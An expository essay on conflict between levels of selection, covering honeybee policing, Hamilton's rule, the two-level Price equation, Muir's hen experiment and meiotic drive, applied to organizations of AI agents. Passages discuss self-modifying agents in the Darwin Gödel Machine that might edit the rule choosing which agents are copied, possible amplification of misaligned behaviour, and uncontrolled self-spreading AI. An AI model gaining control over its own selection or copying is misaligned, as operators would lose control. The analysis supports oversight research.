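# Conflict between levels in evolved organisms and in organizations of AI agents

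## How independent organisms became parts of larger ones

A worker honeybee has ovaries but cannot mate, so her eggs are unfertilised. In bees, ants and wasps, unfertilised eggs can develop into males, so a worker can have sons, though hardly any do. *Male Production*, a set of lecture slides on social insects by Ratnieks, cites 1989 work in which Visscher used an inherited body colour to screen thousands of males and found that only 0.1% of those in colonies with a queen were workers' sons. When the queen dies and the colony fails to raise another, some workers activate their ovaries and start to lay. While she is alive, other workers remove about 99% of worker-laid eggs, according to *Differential Proteomics in Dequeened Honeybee Colonies Reveals Lower Viral Load*. *Drones Do Not Drift between Nests in a Wild Population* similarly puts the workers' share of male brood in the Asian honeybee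 at under 1%.

Some AI systems are now organized in a loosely similar way. One AI agent receives a task and starts other agents, called subagents, to do parts of it, and the group delivers a single result. People who build or oversee such systems have reason to ask whether subagents could come into conflict with their organization, as a honeybee worker that lays eggs does with her colony, and whether the things that keep workers from breeding have counterparts that would work on software. Biologists have a good deal of evidence about the bees, but what we can say about the AI systems rests on some experiments and a lot of inference.

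### Major transitions

The honeybee colony is the product of a major transition, an evolutionary event in which units that reproduced independently became parts of a new, larger individual. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) gives the standard examples. Genes assembled into chromosomes, ancient microbes merged to form the eukaryotic cell (the complex kind found in animals, plants and fungi), single cells gave rise to bodies, and in some lineages whole animals gave rise to eusocial colonies, in which a few members breed and the rest work. Transitions that join relatives are usually called fraternal, and those that join unrelated partners are called egalitarian. Each transition used the products of earlier ones, so life is nested, with genes inside chromosomes, cells inside bodies and bodies inside colonies. At each step, the lower unit is called the part and the higher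 one the collective.

Many animals and microbes cooperate without having gone through a major evolutionary transition. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, set two requirements for one. Units that could once replicate alone must now be able to replicate only as part of the larger unit, and conflict inside the group must be so slight that a biologist can treat the whole group as one organism. Honeybees meet both requirements. Slime moulds meet neither, and their cells gather into a fruiting body when conditions are harsh but can otherwise live singly for many generations. Social aphids have little internal conflict, but a queen can still breed without her workers and soldiers. *Melipona* bees depend on each other fully but have too much conflict. West and colleagues also judge that human societies meet neither requirement, which is a reason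 for caution when comparing a firm, or a team of AI agents modelled on a firm, to an organism.

The idea goes back to two works. Leo Buss argued in 1987 that individuals are themselves products of evolution, and that each new kind of individual was a collective assembled from entities that once reproduced on their own. *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, made the wider claim that a small number of such events had driven the growth of complexity throughout the history of life, and that these events had features in common. Smaller units came together, became specialised, and often lost the ability to replicate alone. Sometimes they could still disrupt the larger unit, as cancers do. West and colleagues read the book as showing that every transition raises the same problem of how the members' potentially selfish interests were overcome.

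Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also counted changes in how organisms store and pass on information, so their list included the genetic code and human language. La, Grochau‐Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity*, object that this mixes different kinds of event. The genetic code and language were major changes, but neither produced a new kind of individual. La and colleagues prefer a narrower sense that includes only changes that did, and West and colleagues also use it. The narrower sense is the relevant one for conflict between a part and its collective, because it requires both to exist.

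### Selection at more than one level

Natural selection requires units that differ, pass on their differences, and leave unequal numbers of copies because of them. Organisms meet these conditions, and genes, cells and colonies can too. A level of selection is any level whose units meet these conditions, and selection can act at more than one level at once.

Selection at one level can favour a trait that selection at another level opposes. For example, a mutation that makes a cell divide faster than its neighbours can spread among the cells of an animal's body. But animals with tumours leave fewer offspring, so a tendency to produce such cells becomes rarer among animals. The cell lineage usually dies with the animal. Rainey points to exceptions in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some marine shellfish, where tumour cells pass from one animal to the next and have persisted for many generations as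 independent lineages.

La and colleagues describe a transition as a change in the level at which these properties are found. At the start, only the parts vary in heritable ways that affect their reproduction. By the end, the collectives do too, and the parts are so specialised that they cannot survive and reproduce alone. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* goes further and describes the end state as one in which selection no longer acts on the parts individually. The transmissible tumours suggest that organisms may approach this state without fully reaching it. Dogs are clearly individuals, yet a dog's cells founded a lineage that evolves at the expense of dogs.

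### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

How much a part can gain by harming the others depends heavily on how closely it is related to them. Relatedness, written *r*, measures how much more likely two parties are to share a gene than two random members of the population. It is 1 for clones, such as the cells of one body, and 1/2 for full siblings with two sets of chromosomes.

Relatedness is calculated differently in bees because males have one set of chromosomes and females have two. All of a male's sperm are identical, so two workers with the same parents share all the genes they got from their father and, on average, half of those they got from their mother. Each parent supplies half of a worker's genes, so the sisters are related by 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A worker's brother has no father, so she shares with him, on average, only half of the genes she got from her mother, or 1/4 of her total. She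 is related to her own son by 1/2.

William Hamilton, the English biologist who founded this line of theory in the 1960s, put relatedness into a rule. A gene for helping a relative spreads when

*br* > *c*

where *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has because of the help, and *c* is the number the helper gives up. If an animal forgoes one offspring and a full sibling thereby raises three more, then 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, which is more than 1, and the gene spreads. If the sibling raises only one more, the left side is 0.5 and the gene declines. The quantity that selection tends to increase is therefore an individual's inclusive fitness: its effect on its own reproduction plus its effect on that of its relatives, each relative counted in proportion to *r*.

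*Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) uses a version of Hamilton's rule for colonies, where a helper gives up *c* offspring of its own to rear *b* additional siblings. Helping spreads when *b* × *r*(siblings) > *c* × *r*(offspring). If the queen mated once and produces equal numbers of sons and daughters, a worker's average relatedness to her siblings is (3/4 + 1/4) / 2 = 1/2, the same as her relatedness to a son. The relatedness terms then cancel, leaving *b* > *c*. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* describes an influential argument that, as a result, any gain in colony output, however small, should be enough for sterile workers to evolve. The argument assumes that a worker's egg replaces the queen's male and female eggs equally.

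The result depends heavily on that assumption. If a worker's son replaces one of the queen's sons and no other offspring, the worker passes on more of her genes by laying, because her relatedness is 1/2 to a son and 1/4 to a brother. So the same relatedness figures that explain why workers help also explain why some of them might breed. Workers do breed in many species. *Origin, behaviour, and genetics of reproductive workers in an invasive ant* cites a survey of 90 species whose workers have functional ovaries. In 69 of them, workers produced males even in colonies with a queen.

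### Evolutionary conflict and its suppression

The disagreement over sons is an evolutionary conflict, meaning that the trait value that best spreads one party's genes or copies differs from the value that best spreads another's. Here the trait is the share of the colony's males that are workers' sons. The queen does best if the share is zero, because she is more closely related to her sons than to her grandsons. A worker does better if some of the males are her own sons. A "difference of interests" here refers to which variants would leave more copies, and doesn't require the queen or the worker to know or want anything.

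Bourke uses the term "conflict" strictly. An animal has to divide its resources between staying alive, which is the work of its body cells, and reproducing, which is the work of its germ cells (the ones that become eggs and sperm). Bourke says this is only a trade-off, although some biologists have called it a conflict between the two kinds of cell. Apart from mutations that arise during life, body cells and germ cells carry the same genes. A muscle cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but every gene in it is also in the germ cells, so whatever split between survival and reproduction best spreads the germ cells' genes also best spreads the muscle cell's. Conflict becomes possible once a mutation makes one cell lineage genetically different from the rest, which is how cancer begins.

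Biologists call a difference of interests within a group potential conflict, and they call it actual conflict when it leads to behaviour that harms the group. Bourke gives the example of colonies whose queen has mated with several males, so that the workers are a mixture of full and half sisters. Each worker's genes would spread best if she raised new queens from among her full sisters, but workers cannot effectively tell full sisters from half sisters inside the nest, so the conflict stays potential. *Conflict Resolution in Insect Societies* (Ratnieks, Foster and Wenseleers, 2006) also distinguishes between whose interests prevail and what reduces the harm to the colony. One party can win outright while the contest continues to harm the colony.

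Bourke defines conflict resolution as any process that reduces, over evolutionary time, the productivity a group loses to actual conflict. Suppression of conflict is a slightly wider term for anything that removes the differences among the parts, their opportunity to gain at the collective's expense, or the gain itself. A body that grows from a single cell starts with almost no genetic differences among its cells. Workers who cannot recognise their full sisters lack the opportunity to favour them. Honeybee workers eat each other's eggs, which biologists call policing, and this removes the gain from laying them. In the last two cases the workers' interests still differ. Ågren, Arnqvist and Rowe (2024), in *The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species*, observe that resolution often addresses the manifestation of a conflict and not its source. They count the single-cell start among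 the rare mechanisms that act on the source more directly, though even there cancer can still arise.

Biologists disagree about how much suppression of conflict contributed to the transitions. In a 2022 book that Bourke reviews, Jacobus Boomsma argued that it contributed very little at the origin of bodies and of insect colonies. In his account, both began from a pair committed for life (two gametes or two mated insects), so relatedness to siblings equalled relatedness to offspring and there was no conflict to resolve. Policing came later. West and colleagues likewise found that active repression of competition played a relatively minor part at many key points, and that the way a group formed mattered a great deal. Bourke accepts Boomsma's argument for bodies, but adds that conflicts among genes, and between the cell's nucleus and its organelles, had already come under control. He disagrees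 about insect colonies, chiefly because workers and queens could have conflicting interests from the start over who should replace a founding queen.

If Boomsma and West and colleagues are right in this dispute, policing among AI agents may be a secondary matter, and anyone studying a group of agents should first ask how it was put together.

### AI organizations and a second kind of conflict

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, define an AI organization as a system of several agents that take on different roles, communicate and work towards a common goal. They use "agent" to mean a single large language model given a role through a prompt, and they exclude systems whose agents compete. The organizations they built include a consultancy, where managers, specialists and interns exchange emails and produce a business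 proposal, and a software team, where a project manager divides a job among coding agents who ask each other for approval. A subagent is an agent that does part of an organization's work, often one that another agent has started and instructed.

Agents like these can have conflicting goals. One of Shen and colleagues' tasks is to write a policy for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. Suppose the project manager told one coding agent to reduce the cost per patient and another to reduce the number of missed cases. Past a certain point, they could not both succeed. This would be a goal conflict, in which two agents, or an agent and its organization, pursue outcomes that cannot both happen, whether or not either of them is ever copied. It would not be an evolutionary conflict, because neither agent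 would leave more copies of itself by achieving its goal, and both would normally stop running when the job was done.

The evolutionary theory of conflict does not carry over to organizations of AI agents, even though the same words (conflict, interest, cheating) fit both. The *b* and *c* in Hamilton's rule count offspring. If nothing about a subagent's conduct affects how many copies of it there will be, *b* and *c* have no equivalent, and there is no benefit for *r* to weight. Applying the rule anyway would also give wrong predictions. Two subagents that run on the same model are as alike as clones, so the rule would seem to predict harmony between them. Yet identical models with opposed instructions will work against each other, as the two coding agents would.

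Subagents can have goals that conflict with their organization's even if they do not evolve. Such conflicts need different remedies from evolutionary ones. A manager can often remove a goal conflict by rewriting the instructions, whereas an evolutionary conflict persists until something changes what gets copied or what the parts can gain from the conflict.

It is debatable whether present AI systems evolve in the relevant sense. Rainey, writing about possible unions of humans and AI, describes today's large language models as persisting and improving through retraining without reproducing independently. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Szathmáry (the co-author of the 1995 book) see more cause for concern. According to *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), they argue that replication, heredity, variation and selection now exist in digital systems too. Müller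 and colleagues distinguish "breeder" settings, where people control the process, from open "ecosystem" settings. The corresponding kinds of system are bred AI, whose copying is decided by people, and self-spreading AI, whose copying depends on its own success in an open environment. Their critic Boudry grants that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thinks they overstate how close it is. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) responds partly by appealing to the precautionary principle, which is a reason to take precautions under uncertainty but not evidence that any existing group of subagents is under selection.

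Judging a particular AI organization must begin with identifying the levels at which copying happens (a model, a prompt, a subagent or the whole arrangement) and how strongly selection acts on each. The next step is to decide which of the conflicts biologists know from genomes, bodies and colonies, if any, the organization resembles. The experiments on AI organizations are easier to interpret after that, since a group of agents can fail for many reasons besides conflict. The last step is to examine how conflict is suppressed and decide whether the group is one individual or still several.

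## Finding the levels at which agents are selected, and measuring selection at each

In an organization of AI agents, people can copy the model, an agent's instructions, a file of notes, or the whole arrangement of roles. Selection may act on one of these and not on the others, so whether the agents are evolving depends on which copies we count.

### Three conditions for selection

The three conditions for selection given earlier (variation, inheritance and unequal success) come from Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970). *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a textbook chapter in the philosophy of biology, quotes his 1985 wording, in which he treats the three together as necessary and sufficient.

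These conditions can also apply to things that aren't alive. Lewontin pointed out that any mechanism of inheritance will do, including a cultural one, and that the individuals need not compete for anything scarce. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. He also described test-tube experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed RNA with its raw materials and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutants. When the mixture contained a chemical that inhibits RNA synthesis, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both took 1.0 minute. The RNA evolved even though the enzyme did the copying. Similarly, a prompt that people or scripts copy needs no drive to reproduce in order to evolve.

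Lewontin also complained that biologists had plenty of theory about selection on units other than the individual but almost no direct evidence for it. The same gap could arise with AI, because it is easier to describe how a prompt or a team could meet the three conditions than to show that one does.

### Candidates for selection in an AI organization

A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds. If every agent in an organization runs on the same weights, the agents do not vary at this level, and selection among them cannot change the weights, however unequally the agents fare. Models do differ from one another, and customers run some far more than others. Copies of a model are exact, but its successor comes from a new round of training and resembles it only as far as the developers reuse their data and methods. Training also favours some behaviours over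 others, but it does this by adjusting one set of weights, not by producing unequal numbers of copies. A measure of selection that counts copies therefore does not apply directly to training.

Instructions vary more readily. Two coding agents on the same model can have different prompts, and whoever sets up the next job can reuse the prompt of the agent that did better. That would meet all three conditions. If that person instead writes fresh prompts for each job without looking at how the last ones did, the prompts still vary, but they aren't inherited, and an agent's success doesn't affect which prompts are used later.

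Memory files are notes that one agent writes and later agents read. A single note may be what persists. Later agents keep some notes, reword others and delete the rest, so a note they tend to keep will outlast others whether or not it helps with the work. A reusable skill is similar. It is a saved procedure, in code or written steps, that an agent loads when a task calls for it, and it can pass from team to team without anyone copying an agent. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, observes that the knowledge of human institutions also passes across organizations as well as down the generations. Agents with nothing else in common may therefore share a skill, and copies of one agent may come to hold different skills.

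Spawned instances, the running agents that another agent has started, look the most like offspring but usually meet Lewontin's conditions least well. A manager's subagents would count as its offspring in Lewontin's sense only if they inherited a trait that distinguished it from other managers, and that trait affected how many agents they started in turn. Normally the size of the job determines that number. But if a manager pasted its own instructions into every subagent's prompt, including a line that recommended delegating as much as possible, that line would increase its own number of copies. It would be under selection even if it made the organization slower.

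People can also save a whole team as a template, with its roles, prompts and reporting lines, and start it again for another job. Templates differ, new copies resemble old ones, and operators have a reason to reuse the ones that produced good work. So in one organization, the templates and notes can meet the three conditions while the weights and running agents do not.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

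*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes an AI system in which all three conditions hold by design. The system started with a single coding agent, made of Python code wrapped around a language model, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code to produce a new agent. The new agent takes a coding test and enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

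The agents' code varies, a child starts with its parent's code, and some agents have more children than others. The underlying model's weights stay frozen, so selection does not act on them. A test with other models confirms that the improvement was in the code. When Zhang and colleagues switched the best agent from the SWE-bench run to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the run had not used, it scored 59.5%, against 19.0% for the original agent on the same model. On o3-mini, the best agent scored 33.0% and the original scored 23.0%.

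The researchers choose parents using a rule they fixed in advance. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its test score and falls with the number of working children it already has, and every agent in the archive keeps some chance. The agents cannot change this rule and can affect how many descendants they have only through their scores, which makes them bred AI, not self-spreading AI. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the test leaves out properties such as safety, this kind of breeding could amplify misaligned behaviour over the generations. They ran everything in isolated environments and found no sign of harmful behaviour.

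Later systems change parts of this arrangement. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search with a measure taken over a clade (an ancestor and all its descendants). *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions others, such as Hyperagents, in which agents can edit the procedure for modifying agents, giving them more control over variation. They would gain control over unequal success if they could also edit the rule that picks parents, which Zhang and colleagues left for future work. Anyone examining an AI organization that breeds its agents should check whether the agents can modify whatever picks the parents.

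### Two meanings of group selection

The Darwin Gödel Machine selects single agents, and selection at one level cannot produce conflict between levels. Once agents work in teams, teams may be under selection too, but "group selection" has two meanings. Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, describes both and credits the distinction to several earlier authors, including Damuth and Heisler (1988). In the first, a group's fitness is the average or total number of offspring its members leave, and the aim is to explain how the mix of individuals changes. In the second, a group's fitness is the number of new groups it founds, and the aim is to explain how the mix of groups changes. Biologists often call the first MLS1 and the second MLS2, where MLS stands for multilevel selection.

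The number of agents and the number of teams can change independently. When a team of ten agents grows to twenty, the number of agents doubles but there is still only one team. If the team instead splits into two groups of five, it becomes two teams with no added agents.

For AI teams, what to count depends on what the operator carries forward. Many teams dissolve after one job, and the next team draws its prompts and skills from a common stock. If better-performing teams contribute more to that stock, it makes sense to count members (or their prompts), because no team has a descendant. If the operator saves whole teams as templates and starts new teams from them, it makes sense to count teams, because each new team has a parent team. Both can happen in the same firm, for example when an operator copies a template unchanged while the agents inside each running team rewrite their shared skills.

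The choice also matters for judging how far a group has gone towards a major transition. As described earlier, La and colleagues require that by the end of the transition the collectives themselves vary in heritable ways that affect their reproduction. Counting members cannot establish this, because teams can influence which agents spread without any team having offspring. Okasha notes that most biological models of group selection count members. The two measurement methods below do the same.

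### The two-level Price equation

George Price published an equation in 1970 for the change that selection causes in a population, and in 1972 he extended it to populations divided into groups.

Give each agent a number *z*, which is 1 if it shares computing time with its teammates and 0 if it does not. The average of *z* over all agents, written *z̄*, is then the proportion of sharers. Let *w* be the number of copies that an agent leaves in the next round, and *w̄* the average of *w*. Assume for now that copies are exact. In the next round each agent's *z* counts *w* times, so the new proportion of sharers is the average of *wz* divided by *w̄*. The change is

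Δ*z̄* = average(*wz*) / *w̄* − *z̄*

and multiplying through by *w̄* gives

*w̄*Δ*z̄* = average(*wz*) − *w̄z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)

The last step is just the definition of covariance, which is positive when sharers leave more copies than average and negative when they leave fewer. If copies are not exact, and an agent's copies differ from it by Δ*z* on average, the same steps give a second term:

*w̄*Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + average(*w*Δ*z*)

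Now take teams of equal size and treat each team as one unit. Let *Z* be the proportion of sharers in a team and *W* the average number of copies that its members leave. The equation with two terms applies to teams as well as to agents:

*w̄*Δ*z̄* = Cov(*W*, *Z*) + average(*W*Δ*Z*)

Here Δ*Z* is the change in a team's own proportion of sharers. But a team is also a small population of agents whose copies are exact, so the equation with one term applies inside it, and *W*Δ*Z* equals the covariance of *w* and *z* among its members. Substituting that in gives the two-level equation:

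*w̄*Δ*z̄* = Cov(*W*, *Z*) + average[Cov within each team(*w*, *z*)]

The first term on the right measures the extent to which teams with more sharers leave more copies per member. The second measures how well sharers do compared with their teammates. Wade (1985) used this division of selection in *Soft Selection, Hard Selection, Kin Selection, and Group Selection* to show how several models of structured populations relate to one another.

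An invented example shows how the two terms can pull in opposite directions. Team A has ten agents, of which eight share computing time. Team B has ten, of which two share. Let *p* be the proportion of sharers in an agent's team, and suppose that each agent leaves 1 + 2*p* − 0.5*z* copies. Everyone gains from having sharers in the team, and each sharer pays 0.5 of a copy for sharing. (Fractions of a copy are averages over many runs.)

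| | Team A | Team B | Both teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharers before copying | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Copies left by each sharer | 2.1 | 0.9 | |
| Copies left by each non-sharer | 2.6 | 1.4 | |
| Copies in all | 22 | 13 | 35 |
| Copies that are sharers | 16.8 | 1.8 | 18.6 |
| Proportion of sharers after copying | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.531 |

The proportion of sharers falls in both teams, from 0.80 to 0.76 in A and from 0.20 to 0.14 in B. But it rises from 0.50 to 0.531 across the two teams combined, because team A, which is mostly sharers, leaves far more copies than team B.

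The two terms account for the rise. Members of team A leave 2.2 copies on average and members of team B leave 1.3, so *w̄* is 1.75. Team A is 0.45 above this average, and its proportion of sharers is 0.3 above the overall proportion of 0.5. Team B is below both by the same amounts. The covariance between teams is therefore 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135, and dividing by 1.75 gives +0.077. Inside each team, *z* has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and each sharer leaves 0.5 fewer copies than a non-sharer, so the covariance is −0.08, and dividing by 1.75 gives −0.046. The two terms add up to +0.031.

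Each of two changes to the set-up removes one term. If the operator leaves each team's total alone but divides the copies equally among its members, every agent in A leaves 2.2 copies and every agent in B leaves 1.3. The within-team term is then zero, and the proportion of sharers rises to 0.577. If copying works as before but each team starts with five sharers, the teams do not differ, so the between-team term is zero and the proportion falls to 0.429. Sharing therefore spreads or declines depending on how the operator sorts the agents into teams, even when the agents and the effects of sharing stay the same.

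The rise also does not last if the teams stay apart and keep growing. Team A soon makes up nearly the whole population, and the proportion of sharers inside it is falling. By the same formula, the overall proportion of sharers peaks at 0.578 after three rounds of copying and is below 0.5 after six. Sharing keeps spreading only if something keeps producing teams that differ in how many sharers they have.

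*The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* calls the equation a simple statistical identity. It holds for any set of counts, whatever caused them, provided that *w* is a number of copies. Harré's version for firms that employ both people and AI agents meets this condition less clearly, because he describes high-performing groups as expanding their influence in the organization. A department whose budget doubles has not necessarily doubled the number of agents that carry its prompts. Harré also gives AI agents their own within-group term and adds terms that pair the fitness of people with the performance of AI agents, and vice versa. These mixed terms do not follow from the derivation above, which pairs each unit's copies with that unit's own trait. The framework may be useful for thinking about firms, but it would measure evolution only where someone had counted the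 copies.

### Muir's hens

Selection on whole groups has worked quickly in practice. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) reported a breeding experiment on White Leghorn hens that began in 1982. Hens that share a cage can peck one another to death, so farmers trim their beaks. A breeder who selects the best individual layers may be selecting birds that do well at the expense of their cage-mates. Muir instead caged each sire family (the daughters of one father) together and kept or rejected it as a whole. For comparison, he maintained an unselected line, with about as many breeders, in single cages.

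The share of selected hens that died within the year fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, with most of the improvement coming by the third. The sixth-generation figure was about the same as the 9.1% among the unselected hens, which had no cage-mates to harm them. The number of eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year, partly because the hens lived longer (348 days on average, up from 169) and partly because they laid more often.

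The experiment compared the selected hens with unselected hens in single cages, so the figures do not show how a line selected hen by hen would have fared in shared cages. Cage-mates were also sisters or half-sisters, so a gene that made a hen less aggressive mostly spared birds likely to carry the same gene. Selection would also favour such a gene under Hamilton's rule, and the experiment does not separate the effect of relatedness from that of selection by cage. It does show that a breeder who selects hens by their group's performance can remove a great deal of harm among group members in a few generations.

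Operators of AI teams face a similar choice. They can keep the prompts of the agents with the best individual scores, or they can keep or discard whole teams. An agent can score well by using up computing time that its teammates need, and a team score would reflect the harm to their work, which the agent's own score would miss. The hen results make it plausible that the choice matters for agents too, though the size of the effect could be quite different.

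### Where the Price equation misleads

The between-team term can be positive even when an agent's team has no effect on how many copies it leaves. Suppose a debugging skill doubles an agent's number of copies, from one to two, whichever team it is in. Again, eight agents in team A have the skill and two in team B do. Members of A leave 1.8 copies on average and members of B leave 1.2, so the between-team term is +0.06 out of a total change of +0.167. Team A does better only because more of its members have the skill. Okasha discusses an older version of this case, from the philosopher Elliott Sober, in which tall organisms are fitter and groups differ in average height. He agrees with Sober that it involves no group selection.

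Contextual analysis, a method that Heisler and Damuth took over from the social sciences in 1987, deals with this by treating the make-up of an agent's team as a second trait of the agent. It fits the regression

*w* = constant + *β*₁*z* + *β*₂*Z* + error

where *β*₁ is the effect of an agent's own trait when its team's make-up stays the same, and *β*₂ is the effect of the team's make-up when the agent's own trait stays the same. On this approach, group selection requires that *β*₂ differ from zero. Since the covariance of *Z* with *z* equals the variance of *Z*, putting the regression into Cov(*w*, *z*) splits the change in a new way:

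*w̄*Δ*z̄* = *β*₁Var(*z*) + *β*₂Var(*Z*)

For the debugging skill, *β*₂ is zero and the whole change counts as individual selection. For the sharing agents, the formula for copies is already in the form of the regression, with *β*₁ = −0.5 and *β*₂ = 2. The variance of *z* over all twenty agents is 0.25 and the variance of *Z* is 0.09. Multiplying each coefficient by its variance and dividing by 1.75 as before gives an individual part of −0.071 and a team part of +0.103. The total is still +0.031, but both parts are larger in magnitude than in the Price equation. The Price equation's between-team term combined the benefit of sharing with part of the loss to sharers, because a team with more sharers also has more of that loss.

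The two methods disagree in the other direction when every group produces the same number of offspring, which biologists call soft selection. Okasha gives an example with fifty organisms, half large and half small, in five groups of ten. Every group leaves exactly twenty offspring, and large organisms produce more than their share. The proportion of small organisms drops from 0.50 to 0.29. The Price equation attributes all of this change to selection within groups, since the groups leave equal numbers of offspring. Contextual analysis also finds a group effect that favours small organisms, because an organism of either size leaves more offspring when its neighbours are small.

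| Case | Between groups (Price) | Within groups (Price) | Group effect (contextual) | Individual effect (contextual) | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that share computing time | +0.077 | −0.046 | +0.103 | −0.071 | +0.031 |
| Skill that helps only its holder | +0.060 | +0.107 | 0 | +0.167 | +0.167 |
| Okasha's small organisms | 0 | −0.21 | +0.14 | −0.35 | −0.21 |

Okasha prefers contextual analysis but concedes that soft selection is awkward for it, because it finds group selection where the groups do not differ in success, which sounds like a contradiction. He answers that selection at a level requires differences in success at that level only when success means founding new groups, whereas both methods count members. He does not claim that this settles the matter.

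Soft selection is realistic for AI, because an operator may well give every team the same quota of agents. If teams A and B each received the same number of places in the next round, and each agent's share of its team's places stayed the same, the proportion of sharers would fall from 0.50 to 0.451. This seemingly fair quota would remove team A's advantage, which was the only thing that made sharing spread.

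Both methods also need someone to define the groups, and the arithmetic works even for groups drawn at random. Okasha endorses a definition by Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, on which an organism's group consists of the organisms whose trait affects its fitness, so the group can differ from trait to trait. For AI agents, these groups don't have to match the teams on the organization chart. The group for sharing computing time is all the agents that draw on the same allowance, and the group for a misleading note is all the agents that read the same memory file.

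When the methods disagree, more counting of the same kind will not help. *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* (2021) argues that statistics from a single experimental treatment cannot tell the possible causes apart, so treatments must be compared. Biologists find such experiments slow and expensive, but an operator of AI agents can move an agent to another team, run the job again and see whether the agent's number of copies changes. Even then, the two effects can be cleanly separated only if they add up, as they do in the formula for sharing. If non-sharers gained more than sharers did from teammates who share, there might be no single right answer to how much of the change the team caused.

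### When nothing is inherited

All of this assumes that copies resemble their originals. Suppose that the two teams leave 35 copies as before, but the operator starts every new agent from standard prompts, half of which tell the agent to share. The covariance between sharing and copies still contributes +0.031, but the term for inexact copying now contributes −0.031, so the proportion of sharers stays at 0.50. Some agents did better than others, but this has no effect on the next round. The same is true when a manager shuts down slow subagents and keeps fast ones running, if the next job starts afresh.

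An observer has to check the other things that could carry a difference forward before concluding that nothing is inherited. If an operator restarts every agent from a standard prompt but keeps the shared notes, differences among the notes are still inherited, even though differences among the prompts no longer are.

If every such route is closed, there is no evolutionary conflict between the agents and their organization, because no trait value spreads through copying. Their goals can still conflict. Two subagents whose prompts tell each to finish its own part as early as possible may both hold on to computing time that the other needs, and the organization may miss its deadline. Scoring agents by team, as Muir scored hens by cage, would not help, because there is no next generation to improve. The operator would have to change the prompts or stop letting the agents allocate computing time.

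## Conflicts inside genomes, bodies and insect colonies, and what holds each down

Biologists have closely studied conflict between parts and collectives in chromosomes that get into more than their share of sperm, mitochondria that multiply at the cell's expense, body cells that become cancers, and insect workers that lay eggs. Different mechanisms limit these conflicts. For chromosomes and mitochondria, experimenters have removed a restraint and measured the effects.

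### Chromosomes that enter more than half of the sperm

An animal usually has two copies of each chromosome and passes on one of them in each sperm or egg. Meiosis, the cell division that produces sperm and eggs, normally gives both copies an equal chance. Some stretches of DNA have a better than equal chance of being passed on, which biologists call meiotic drive. Driving DNA is one kind of selfish genetic element, where "selfish" means only that the DNA increases its own transmission at the expense of other genes in the genome (Ågren and Clark 2018, *Selfish genetic elements*).

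In the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, a version of the second chromosome called *Segregation Distorter* gets into nearly all the offspring of a male with one copy of it, by killing the sperm that don't carry it. Those sperm carry an ordinary second chromosome, which has a target called *Responder*, a short DNA sequence repeated hundreds of times. Sperm with the distorter lack a sensitive target and survive. The male loses much of his sperm, which costs him some of his fertility.

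The chromosome's frequency is below 10% in wild populations, even though this advantage might be expected to let it take over. To find out why, Chang, Handler and colleagues studied 90 inbred strains of flies from North Carolina (*Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, 2025). They first checked whether most flies had lost the target, and found only two strains that seemed likely to be insensitive. A chromosome needs more than about 100 repeats to be vulnerable, and the strains averaged between 946 and 1,782, depending on the counting method.

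The team then bred males with one chromosome from a strain and one strongly distorting chromosome, and counted how many of their offspring inherited the distorter. The share would be 50% without drive and 100% with unsuppressed drive. In 74 of the 88 sensitive strains the share was below 90%, which the team took as evidence of suppressors, genes elsewhere in the genome that interfere with the killing. (The paper's abstract gives a lower count, 52 of 90.) The team also made each cross in both directions, so some males had the strain's own X chromosome and others had one without suppressors. In 46 strains, a significantly smaller share of offspring inherited the distorter when the father had the strain's own X, so suppressors on the X chromosome must be common.

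Suppressors can benefit the flies that carry them. Among males with the distorter, those with one strong suppressor left 225 offspring on average, compared with 104 for those without it. A suppressor with this effect should spread wherever the distorter is common enough. But suppression may not be the only reason the distorter is rare. Distorting chromosomes often contain inversions, reversed stretches of DNA that keep the distorter and its helper genes together by preventing exchange with the other copy of the chromosome. Harmful mutations build up where there is little exchange, and these may also keep the distorter rare. Chang and colleagues note that suppressors are common in Texas, where the distorter is absent, so some may have spread for other reasons.

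### Why most of the genome opposes a distorter

The biologist Egbert Leigh gave a general reason to expect suppressors. A selfish element benefits itself and perhaps a few genes inherited with it, but harms the animal's other genes. Those genes are far more numerous, and any of them can gain from a mutation that suppresses the element. Leigh compared the genome to a parliament in which the majority outvotes a small cabal.

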